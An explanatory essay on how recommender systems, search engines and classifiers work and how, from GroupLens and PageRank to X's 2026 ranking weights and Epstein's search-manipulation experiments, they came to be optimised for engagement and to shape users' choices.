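# How search, recommendation and classification systems came to shape human choices

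## How ranking and classification work, and what counts as influencing a choice

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular person. A search engine selects and orders items in response to a query. A classifier assigns a case (an email, a loan application, a photograph) to a category, or gives the probability that it belongs there. Engineers built all three to make predictions, such as what a person wants, which page answers a question, or whether a message is spam. Since the 1990s, companies have given these systems goals that depend on what people do next. They then developed ways to measure and target the changes the systems cause, and more recently have let some of the systems decide or act on a person's behalf.

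### One request through a recommender

Most large recommenders share a design, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, drawing on the experience of people who build them. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When someone opens the app, a fast, rough step narrows the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower ranking step then scores each candidate. Often a last step compares the top items with one another to keep near-duplicates out of the feed.

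The social network X (formerly Twitter) is the best public example because it has released much of its code, first in March 2023 and several times since. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), the 2025 version gathers about 1,700 posts for each request. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of the user's interests find the rest. Filters drop posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe.

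Then comes the prediction. X (2026) lists fifteen possible actions in the documentation for its May 2026 release, among them liking, replying, reposting and lingering on a post, and also blocking the author and reporting the post. For every candidate, a neural network takes in the viewer's recent history and estimates the probability that this viewer will perform each action. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

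score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is its weight. X published working weights in August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report.

Some invented probabilities show how this plays out. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Its score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or about 0.077. Post B has a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and the same chance of a report, which comes to about 0.147. So B goes above A, although the viewer is less likely to like it. Now raise B's chance of a report to one in a thousand. Its score falls to −0.064 and it drops below A. (A claim went round that one report cancels 468 likes, which is 234 divided by 0.5. The blogger points out the mistake: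 the weights multiply what the model expects of this one viewer, and the formula never counts the likes or reports a post has already received.)

In calculating the score, estimating how a user will react is a forecasting task, while deciding how much each reaction is worth is a judgment by the platform, as Li and Gao (2026) explain in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. In 2023 X weighted a reply at 13.5 and a like at 0.5, a ratio of 27 to 1. By August 2026 the ratio was 10 to 1. Such a change can reorder every feed even if all the forecasts stay the same. The weights have since changed again. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026, Mick reports a weight of 0.708 for a like and a penalty for "not interested" that had grown from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

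The August code then adjusts the weighted sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and posts from accounts the viewer does not follow lose a quarter of theirs. The system picks 50 posts to show 35, because a final visibility check may remove some.

The system then logs what it showed and what the viewer did, and uses the log to make its next predictions and eventually to retrain the model. Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, calculates that an hour a day on TikTok for four years could leave records of over half a million videos for one user. The log is also skewed. People pay more attention to posts near the top, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of interest than a click on the sixth, and the log holds no responses to items that the earlier version of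 the system never showed.

By Narayanan's figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and users on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are therefore not good in the everyday sense, but they are useful in aggregate, over millions of people and posts.

Outsiders can check only part of this. In X's 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. These gaps are concentrated in the parts that filter and rank. The weights X published later fill only some gaps of this kind. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

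### Objectives, engagement and the feedback loop

A system's objective is the quantity its engineers train or tune it to maximize, and someone has to choose that quantity. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) breaks the process into three steps: people identify an outcome they care about, turn it into a metric, and use the metric to adjust what the system recommends. The metric can leave out much of what people care about in the outcome.

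For social feeds, the metric is nearly always some form of engagement, meaning measured use of the service, such as clicks, likes, comments, watch time and return visits. Narayanan gives a practical reason for this in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A company may want advertising revenue, contented users or perhaps even a healthier public debate, but those goals don't help a program decide which post to show one person at a given moment. Engagement is useful for that decision because every item shown produces a response within seconds.

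Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that is "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. That correlation is an assumption and may not hold. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) observe in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a person may reply to a post out of anger, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. The log records the reply and the viewing time, but not the reasons for them.

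Because the log becomes training data, recommenders run in a feedback loop in which the system's outputs change behaviour and that behaviour shapes the next outputs. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes the steps. The software chooses what to present, the user responds, and the response serves as the software's reward and updates its model of the user. Some loops settle down, as when a search engine answers a question and the person leaves satisfied. Others amplify their own effects. For example, a video app might show someone a few cooking clips on thin evidence. The person watches two of them because they are there, and the app classifies the person as a cooking enthusiast. That classification may become accurate by the end of the month, since people acquire tastes from what they see. The log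 doesn't show whether the app discovered the interest or helped to create it.

To find out what a change to the system does, companies run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to two versions and compare what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, with enough users any sizeable difference between the groups comes from the versions themselves. Burr and colleagues liken the method to a clinical trial and mention that Google used it to choose among 41 shades of blue for its links. According to Stray and colleagues, recommender teams usually try a change on stored data first, then on small groups of users, and then on more users if the results look good. Teams often limit how much a later change may lower another metric they want to protect.

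### Search engines and classifiers

A search engine works in much the same way, but starts with a query. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes sorting hundreds of billions of pages by the words of the query, the relevance and usability of each page, the expertise of its source, and the searcher's location and settings. Google uses human raters as well as user behaviour to judge changes. It made 4,500 improvements in 2020 and tests changes with thousands of trained raters, according to its *Helping people and businesses learn how Search works*. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*, a summary of a Google witness's testimony in the US antitrust trial, lists click and query data among the things that shape results, so search has a feedback loop too. The query constrains this loop more than a feed's, because somebody who types "bus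 timetable" will notice irrelevant results such as celebrity gossip. A searcher who leaves quickly has also often found the answer, whereas a feed's operator usually wants the user to stay.

A classifier produces a score for each case, and a cut-off turns the score into an action. Suppose a spam filter gives a message a 70% probability of being spam. The filter hides the message if the cut-off is 60% and lets it through if the cut-off is 80%. Lowering the cut-off catches more spam but also hides more genuine messages. Unless the classifier is perfect, no cut-off avoids both missing spam and hiding genuine messages, so whoever sets it is deciding which error is worse.

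The same post can reach an account's followers but be hidden from strangers. X checks posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow with classifiers tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even if they also flag some legitimate posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that X skips when the viewer follows the account, because a false alarm there would hide something the viewer had asked to receive.

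### Three questions about a video app at midnight

Suppose someone opens a video app at midnight, meaning to watch one video and go to sleep. The app has one prominent slot, which it can fill with either a new episode of a series they follow or an equally long compilation of funny accidents.

An app that ranks by predicted viewing fills a slot with the video the person is most likely to watch if it appears there. If the model predicts a 90% chance for an episode and a 40% chance for a compilation, the app shows the episode.

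To estimate the causal effect of showing a video, we need to compare the chance that the person watches it when the app shows it with the chance that they would watch it anyway. Suppose the forecasts are 90% for the episode and 40% for the compilation if the app shows them. Without the app's suggestion, the person would probably search for the episode anyway, with a chance of 85%, but would look for the compilation only 2% of the time. Showing the episode therefore adds 5 percentage points, while showing the compilation adds 38. Ranked by effect, the compilation comes first, even though none of the forecasts was wrong.

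*A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) gives this treatment effect as Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with the recommendation minus the outcome without it. Marketing researchers also call it uplift and have built targeting methods on it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because this midnight happens only once, with one video in the slot. The same person tomorrow night counts as a new case, since mood and occasion will have changed. Researchers can estimate the average effect over many people, ideally from a randomised experiment. Ordinary logs can be badly misleading. In one of the survey's examples, a woman finishes an action film because it is popular, and the system infers that she likes action films.

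The third question is what the app should do. Data alone cannot answer it, because the answer also depends on the app's objective. If the objective is viewing time tonight, the app should show the compilation. If it is to keep the viewer subscribed next year, either video could be the better choice. If it is to help the viewer carry out the plan they arrived with, the app might show the episode and then switch itself off, an option that no ranking of videos would include. The history of these systems since the 1990s is largely a shift from the first question to the second and third.

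### Kinds of influence

The same app can affect the viewer's choice through information, persuasion, nudges, coercion or manipulation. Information gives a person relevant facts and leaves them to weigh those facts, as when the app displays the episode's running time. Persuasion openly makes a case for one option, for instance by quoting a critic's reasons for watching. A nudge, such as autoplay, changes the order, timing or default of options without removing any or altering their price. Coercion removes options or attaches conditions to them, and Burr and colleagues count an advertisement that the viewer cannot skip as a mild case. Manipulation uses hidden means or exploits a weakness instead of giving reasons. For example, the app might detect that this viewer cannot stop watching when upset, and choose upsetting clips.

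The boundaries between these categories are imprecise. Burr and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence without coercion or deception, so they count nudges as persuasion. They treat deception, such as a thumbnail that misrepresents a video, as a separate category. Philosophers disagree more seriously about manipulation and how it affects a person's autonomy.

Every ranking influences people to some degree, because something has to come first and few people reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Even a chronological feed favours people who post often. It is therefore more useful to ask when a system *selects for* influence than whether it has any. A system selects for influence when it comes to show things because of the change in behaviour or belief they are expected to cause.

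In Burr and colleagues' framework, a program would count as influencing choices if its reward depends on what the user does, because it can earn more reward by steering the user. That seems too broad for this purpose, as it includes a bookshop's program that just predicts purchases well. A stricter test is whether anything in the process compares what people do with what they would otherwise have done. Ranking by treatment effect involves that comparison, while ranking by predicted clicks does not.

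A/B testing makes even the stricter test harder to apply. A team can build a feed entirely out of predictive models, try a hundred variants on randomly chosen users, and keep the ones that raise watch time. The team keeps those variants because they changed what people did, whether or not anyone on the team thought of it as influence. This selection happens when the team decides what to launch, so someone reading the ranking code would not find it.

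## 1994 to 2018: from predicting relevance to maximising clicks and watch time

### Finding what people already liked

By 1994 Usenet, a worldwide system of bulletin boards, had more than 8,000 discussion groups and carried over 100 megabytes of new text a day, far more than anyone could read. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described software for filtering it. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the software predicted how a reader would rate an unopened article from the ratings of people who had agreed or disagreed with that reader before. This method, called collaborative filtering, does not require any analysis of the text.

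The software first computes a correlation, between −1 and 1, for each pair of readers from the articles both have rated. Then it starts from a reader's own average and adjusts it:

prediction = own average + Σ(correlation × other reader's deviation) ÷ Σ|correlation|

A deviation here is a person's rating of the new article minus that person's own average. In an invented example, Ana's average rating is 3, and her ratings have a correlation of 1 with Ben's and −0.5 with Cleo's. Ben rates the article two points above his average, and Cleo rates it one point below hers. Ana's predicted rating is 3 + (2 + 0.5) ÷ 1.5, or about 4.7. Cleo's below-average rating raises the prediction because she and Ana tend to disagree.

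All this works only if people's tastes stay stable. Resnick and colleagues wrote that for most kinds of articles preferences were "likely to be fairly stable over time", but they had little evidence either way. An earlier study of five people's taste in news had found almost no correlation between them. The pilot test of GroupLens had four participants, who reported that after a slow start the predictions came to match their interests fairly closely. The designers noticed that if people read only what one version of the software recommends, their ratings make a biased test of any other version. For the next trial, they asked participants to read and rate every article in a fixed set. The programs people used to read Usenet also recorded how long they spent on each article, but GroupLens did not yet use this data in its predictions.

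Google's founders took their evidence from links. In 1998 Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, presented a prototype covering 24 million pages. Its PageRank score treats a link as a citation and gives more weight to citations from pages that are themselves well cited:

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)]

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C is the number of outgoing links on each of them, and d is usually 0.85. A page with a score of 4 and two outgoing links adds 0.85 × 4 ÷ 2, or 1.7, to each page it links to. Since every score depends on others, the computer repeats the calculation until the scores barely change. Each page's final score is proportional to how often a "random surfer" would land on it, if the surfer followed a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to a page at random.

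Google ranked pages by combining PageRank with how well the query matched the words on the page, in its title and in links pointing to it. To weight these factors, the team saved trusted users' evaluations of search results and checked each change to the formula against them. Brin and Page already worried about how running a search engine as a business would affect such a formula. A search for "cellular phone" on their prototype returned a study of phones and driver distraction near the top, and they doubted that a search engine selling phone advertisements could justify that result to its advertisers.

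In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, launched the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict customers' film ratings. It released about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films, and offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement on its own software. As *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) explains, contestants had to predict a set of more recent ratings that Netflix had withheld. The judges squared the difference between each prediction and the true rating, averaged the squares and took the square root. On this measure Netflix's software scored 0.9525, so a winner needed 0.8572 or less.

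The most effective single technique was probably matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The software finds the numbers by fitting known ratings, so nobody has to decide in advance what each one stands for, such as a liking for war films. No single technique was enough to win, and the winning team blended many models to reach an error of 0.8567 in July 2009. A rival entry matched that score to four decimal places but lost because it arrived twenty minutes later. More than 50,000 contestants had taken part over nearly three years, and the winner had cut the error by a little under a tenth of a star. Netflix decided that the last gains in accuracy did not justify the engineering work needed to use them.

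Collaborative filtering, and especially the contest, treated preferences as something people already had and software had to find. Contestants modelled changes in ratings over time, but customers had already given those ratings, between 1998 and 2005, so the predictions could not affect them. Outside the contest, recommendations may have influenced ratings. Average ratings rose noticeably from early 2004. The cause is not publicly known, but Feuerverger and colleagues list the introduction of a recommender among the possible causes.

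### Learning from clicks

Few people bother to give ratings, but clicks take no extra effort and accumulate by the million. In 2002 the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims showed in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* how a search engine could learn from clicks.

Joachims had data suggesting that one cannot simply count a click as evidence that a page is relevant. On a search engine at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers had compared three ranking methods that people judged to differ substantially in quality. The average position of the clicked links was nearly the same for all three. Users scan perhaps the first ten results and click the most promising of those, even when the ranking is bad.

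Clicks can indicate which search results a person prefers. If someone reads from the top and clicks results 1 and 3 but not 2, they probably prefer 3 to 2, because they saw 2 and skipped it. In Joachims's example, the person also clicks result 7, so they probably prefer 7 to 2, 4, 5 and 6 as well. The clicks don't show how the person would rank 1, 3 and 7 against each other.

These pairs serve as training examples. The engine scores a page by adding up weighted features, such as the number of words it shares with the query, and the learning program searches for weights that rank the preferred page in each pair higher. It usually can't get every pair right, so it balances ranking errors against the simplicity of the solution. In a test with one group of users, the resulting engine beat Google after training on only a few hundred examples.

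People click high results partly because they are ranked high. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, a reprint of a 2005 paper, tracked searchers' eyes and compared their clicks with relevance judgments made by hand. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased", but that the preferences between results that clicks imply are reasonably accurate. A click on result 3 can show that 3 should have been above 2, but the method never produces evidence that 2 was rightly above 3. A program trained on enough of these pairs therefore tends to reverse the existing ranking.

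Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for position directly. Their simplest model splits a click into two steps:

P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(user clicks, having looked)

If everyone looks at the first result and one person in five looks at the sixth, a click on the sixth should count five times as much. Dividing each click by the chance that the result was seen removes the bias towards higher-ranked results on average, provided that every relevant result had some chance of being seen. If nobody ever looks at position 200, a relevant result there gets no clicks to weight.

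The correction also needs those viewing probabilities, which are hard to estimate from the ordinary log. The researchers estimated them by randomly swapping results into the top position in a pilot experiment, which they kept small because shuffled rankings are worse for the people searching.

### A front page that experiments on its readers

Recommending news is harder because a story may be old by the time a site has collected enough clicks to judge it. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) treated Yahoo's front page as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must play several slot machines to find out which pays best. Editors kept a small pool of articles for the page's one prominent slot and refreshed the pool every hour. At each visit, the program picked an article and recorded whether the visitor clicked, but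 learned nothing about the articles it didn't show. The approach was "contextual" because the program also took account of who was visiting.

Their algorithm, LinUCB, gives each article a score with two parts:

score = θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The list x describes the visitor and the list θ holds the article's learned weights, so θ·x is the estimated chance of a click. The second part is an exploration bonus. The table A records what kinds of visitors have already seen the article, and the square root is large when few of them were like this one, which makes the estimate less certain. The constant α sets how much that uncertainty counts. The program shows the article with the highest score, which may be one with a lower but less certain estimate.

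After the visit, the algorithm updates only the weights for the article it showed. It adds xxᵀ to A and, if the visitor clicked, adds x to a running total b. The new weights are θ = A⁻¹b.

The arithmetic is simpler if we ignore the differences between visitors and set x to 1. Each article's A then starts at 1 and grows by one per showing. Its score is the estimated click rate, which is clicks divided by A, plus a bonus of α/√A. If α is 0.2, an established article with 999 showings and 50 clicks scores 0.05 + 0.006, or 0.056. A new article with 24 showings and one click scores 0.04 + 0.04, or 0.08, so the program shows it despite its lower estimated click rate. If the visitor clicks, the new article's score rises to 0.116; if not, it falls to 0.078. If the first sixteen of these further showings all pass without a click, its score falls below the established article's, and the program switches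 back.

Yahoo started with more than a thousand categories covering each visitor's age group, gender, location and past behaviour, and reduced them to six numbers. Five of these measured how closely the visitor resembled each of five groups of readers.

Li and colleagues tested the method on about 36 million events from one week in May 2009, for which Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles to randomly chosen visitors. They replayed the log, kept the events in which the algorithm picked the article the visitor had seen, let it learn from those, and discarded the rest. The comparison method ignored who was visiting and mostly showed the article with the best click rate so far, with an occasional random choice. It got about 1.6 times as many clicks as random selection, and LinUCB got 12.5% more than the comparison method. Running a separate bandit for each of the five groups gave an 11.6%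 gain, so most of LinUCB's improvement came from a coarse division of the audience. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shared information between articles beat the comparison method by 20%.

The proof that the replay is a fair test assumes that each visit is independent of the others. The replay therefore cannot measure whether a month of celebrity stories leaves a reader wanting more of them. It keeps the old assumption that readers' tastes are stable.

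GroupLens and the Netflix contestants learned from opinions people had offered. A bandit gathers its own data by choosing what to show partly to see how people respond, so it experiments on some visitors to improve its choices for later ones. With headlines, the harm to those visitors is a slightly duller story. The same procedure would work for any response a computer can count, and no step in it checks whether the response is good for the person giving it.

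### From clicks to watch time and return visits

YouTube used to rank videos by clicks. A misleading thumbnail could get clicks as easily as a good video, and a click counted the same even if the viewer left after five seconds. In 2012 the company began to rank by watch time instead. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president, recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change, reasoning that the lost views had been worth little to viewers.

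*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the system that followed, which uses one neural network to find candidate videos and a second to rank them by expected watch time. The second network is trained to tell clicked videos from unclicked ones. Each clicked example is weighted by how long the person watched, and each unclicked example has a weight of one. As a result, the odds the network learns are close to the expected watch time per showing.

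Suppose YouTube shows two videos 100 times each. Ten people click the first and watch for one minute on average, while four click the second and watch for eight minutes on average. Ranking by clicks puts the first video ahead, ten to four. Weighted odds divide the total minutes watched by the number of times the video was shown but not clicked. They are 10 ÷ 90, or 0.11, for the first video and 32 ÷ 96, or 0.33, for the second, which puts the second ahead by three to one.

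To counter the feedback loop, the engineers trained the first network on everything people watched, including videos embedded on other websites, because a system that learned only from its own recommendations would be poor at recommending anything new. They still relied on A/B tests with live users for the final decision on any change.

Netflix went through a similar change when it moved from posting DVDs to streaming. According to Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, a star rating was once the main sign that a customer had watched a disc. Streaming let the company record what people watched, when, on which device, and which recommendations they passed over. A typical member loses interest after looking for 60 to 90 seconds and considering 10 to 20 titles, and may then leave. Netflix came to judge its algorithms by A/B tests of whether members kept subscribing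 and watching.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimate that recommendations influence about 80% of viewing hours on Netflix, with search accounting for the rest. The figure counts how members arrived at what they watched, so it doesn't measure how much recommendations changed their viewing. The paper also claims that years of work on personalisation cut monthly cancellations by several percentage points. This is better evidence of an effect, though it is the company's own estimate.

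A service that optimises for several kinds of response has to put them on one scale. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the shopping company JD.com. The reward for each recommendation is a weighted sum of clicks, how far the person scrolls, and how soon they come back. The last term is a constant divided by the time between visits, so it is four times as large for a customer who returns after one day as for one who returns after four. The system uses reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward over a series of recommendations. Rewarding quick returns assumes that satisfied people come back sooner, but people also come back out of habit.

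### Facebook's weights

An example with three posts shows how much a single weight can matter. A formula scores each post on its forecast likes and comments. The forecasts stay fixed and a like is always worth 1 point, so only the value of a comment changes.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 1 | Score if a comment is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's baby photo | 30% | 4% | 0.34 | 0.90 |
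| News of a bridge reopening | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Row about parking | 5% | 9% | 0.14 | 1.40 |

The parking row moves from last to first as comments earn more points. It passes the bridge row when a comment is worth a little under 2 points, and the baby row when a comment is worth more than 5.

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", chiefly among friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The weights given to each type of interaction became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former employee, released internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the poster and the person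 responding were.

Facebook's ranking formula did not distinguish warm comments from furious ones. The company's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now spread further. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. This is one team's account of its own conduct, with no comparison group, but it describes people changing what they post in response to the algorithm, an effect that a test on readers alone would miss.

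Facebook also had some evidence from changing the weights back. *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (Merrill and Oremus, *Washington Post*, 2021) traced the history of the angry emoji. Since 2017, an angry reaction had counted for five likes, as did the other emoji reactions. In 2019 company data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. This was only a correlation, since bad posts may simply make people angry. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero. According to internal documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not fall. This is much better evidence that the weight had mattered, although it comes from internal summaries.

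Facebook's spokesman told the *Journal* that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true and a fair reply to anyone who says the 2018 formula divided the country, but it doesn't address the narrower finding about what the formula put in people's feeds.

### Ranking in 2025 and 2026

X's current formula is still a weighted sum, of fifteen predicted actions, and has the same form as Facebook's in 2018. The method of making the predictions has changed more. When Twitter first published its code in 2023, the ranking network had about 48 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and used thousands of features that engineers had designed, such as statistics about the author and the viewer. X's 2026 documentation describes a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which takes as input the sequence of posts a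 person has recently responded to. The engineers say they have removed every hand-designed feature, but they still choose the weights in the sum.

Companies use different data to make recommendations. Netflix says it uses a member's preferred languages, their devices and how long they watched a title, among other signals, but not their age or gender. Yahoo's 2009 system used both. Leaving them out may matter less than it seems, because a long viewing history can reveal a good deal about someone's age.

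Some companies have also borrowed the training method of language models. A generative recommender learns to predict a user's next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai et al., 2024) describes such a model at Meta, Facebook's parent company, with 1.5 trillion parameters. The model improved the company's metrics by 12.4% in A/B tests.

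The Chinese video app Kuaishou has used the approach to replace the usual steps of finding candidate videos and then ranking them. The system, described in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), gives every video a short string of codes, so that similar videos share codes. The model reads a user's history and writes out the codes of the videos to show next, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. Engineers then tune it with a score for how well users are likely to respond. By mid-2025 it handled about a quarter of the requests on Kuaishou's main app and its lighter version. It raised the time people spent in the main app by 0.54%, or about 39 seconds for someone who spends two hours a day there, and in the lighter version by 1.24%.

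## 2006 to 2016: measuring the change a system causes, and targeting it

Companies mostly kept their A/B tests private. From 2006, researchers published similar large randomised experiments, which gave outsiders some idea of how much the selection and order of items change what people do. Meanwhile, marketers used data from randomised campaigns to identify people whose behaviour a message would change.

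### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

In 2006 Salganik, Dodds and Watts published *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, which described a website they had built, now usually called Music Lab. On it, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned this second group to eight "worlds", each with its own download counts. Every world started with the same songs and all counts at zero, so if different songs became hits in different worlds, the reason had to be chance, amplified by people following one another.

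The researchers ran the experiment twice. In one version, the songs appeared in random positions in a grid. In the other, participants who could see the download counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which is a very simple recommender.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song takes nearly all of them. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts, and the sorted column produced more inequality than the grid. The researchers measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share of downloads across all 28 pairs of worlds. A song with 6% of downloads in one world and 2% in another contributes a difference of 4 percentage points for that pair. These differences were larger than those between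 random halves of the group that saw no counts, and larger still with the sorted column.

The experiment measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. This is a problem for software that learns tastes from popularity, because eight models of what teenagers like, each trained on the log from one world, would have made different predictions about most of the songs.

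Salganik and colleagues acknowledged that, unlike a real market, the site had few songs and no advertising, and participants couldn't talk to each other. The researchers expected social influence to be stronger outside the experiment. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results from a quite different pool of participants.

A more serious difficulty is that the songs with the highest counts were also at the top of the sorted column, so participants may have been following the crowd or just starting at the top of the list. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalyzed the data and split each choice into a decision to try a song and a decision to download it. In their model, other people's choices and a song's placement affected which songs people tried, but made no material difference to whether they downloaded a song after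 listening to it. On this reading, the rankings changed what participants paid attention to but not their taste in music.

### What position does by itself

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a post's position from that of its popularity. The researchers took snapshots of ten posts from r/popular, the feed Reddit shows to visitors who haven't logged in, and rotated them so that each post appeared at every rank with the same neighbours. Each of 585 American Reddit users looked at three of these feeds and picked one to three posts from each that they would like to read. Only some participants saw the numbers of upvotes and comments.

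Moving a post from the top to ranks 6 to 10 cut its odds of selection by about 40%. (Odds are the chance of being picked divided by the chance of not being picked, so the number of picks fell by less, about a third, from 628 for the top post to an average of 411 for each of the five lowest ranks.) Yet when the researchers asked people how they had chosen, 94% mentioned the content of the posts and only 4.6% mentioned position. These answers may well have been honest, because someone who reads from the top and stops after finding three good posts has chosen each for its content without ever considering the post in ninth place.

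Rank had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people judged a post to be, which fits what Krumme and colleagues found about songs. The upvote and comment counts had no detectable effect on anything, perhaps because every post that reaches r/popular already has a lot of both. The experiment was somewhat artificial because participants looked at screenshots and had to pick something, so the results concern how people divide their attention among ten posts. It didn't measure whether a better ranking would have kept anyone on Reddit for longer.

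### Search rankings and undecided voters

Even if a result's position affects only attention, it can still affect beliefs when people form an opinion from the few pages they read. Robert Epstein, a psychologist, and Ronald Robertson tested this in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), a paper that Epstein (2023) later attached to testimony before a US Senate committee. They had good reason to expect an effect. They cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, in which 91.5% were on the first page of results and 32.5% were on the first result.

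Their first three experiments took place in San Diego, with 102 people in each. Participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates in Australia's 2010 election, and said which one they would vote for. Then they had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which gave everyone the same 30 real search results on five pages. For one group, the results ran from the most pro-Gillard to the most pro-Abbott. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions again.

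Epstein and Robertson summarised the result with a measure they called vote manipulation power:

VMP = (x′ − x) ÷ x

Here x is the number of people in the two biased groups who supported the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number afterwards. In the first experiment, the VMP was 48.4%. This is a percentage of the people who already supported the candidate, not of everyone in those groups. If 50 people in 100 began as supporters, a VMP of 48% means that about 74 ended as supporters, so 24 people in 100 changed their minds.

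Three quarters of the people in the biased groups gave no sign of noticing anything wrong. In the second experiment, the researchers disguised the bias by swapping the results in positions 4 and 27, which put one page favouring the opponent on the first screen. The share who gave no sign of noticing rose to 85%, though a difference of that size could be chance. The VMP was 63.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 81%. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants.

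Two larger studies followed, one with people from all 50 American states and one with voters in India during the 2014 general election, which brought the total to 4,556 participants. The estimated shift across the five experiments was 20% or more, and much higher in some demographic groups. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all*, a 2024 paper from Epstein's group, reports that the 8.6% of the American sample who noticed the bias moved even further towards the favoured candidate than the others did.

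The laboratory effect seems to be repeatable. The 2024 paper extends it to topics unrelated to elections. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), 208 people who used an ordinary biased results page showed a VMP of 44.1%, close to the original. In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), Epstein's group suggests why the effect is so large. Most searches are for simple facts, and the top result usually has the right answer, so people learn every day to trust the top result and keep trusting it when they ask a question that has no right answer.

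The experiments' implications for real elections are much less clear. The San Diego participants knew almost nothing about the candidates (they rated their familiarity at 1.4 out of 10 on average), and Kadoodle was nearly their only source of information. They gave their voting intentions minutes after reading, whereas actual voters have weeks to hear the other side from opponents, newspapers and relatives.

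The paper offers a way to calculate which elections a biased ranking could swing. Suppose 10% of voters are undecided and use the search engine, and they would otherwise split evenly. A VMP of 20% would raise the favoured candidate's support among these voters from 5% of the electorate to 6% and lower the opponent's from 5% to 4%, moving the margin by two points. Many elections are closer than that. But the calculation assumes that the real results page is as lopsided as the experimental one and that the change of mind lasts until polling day.

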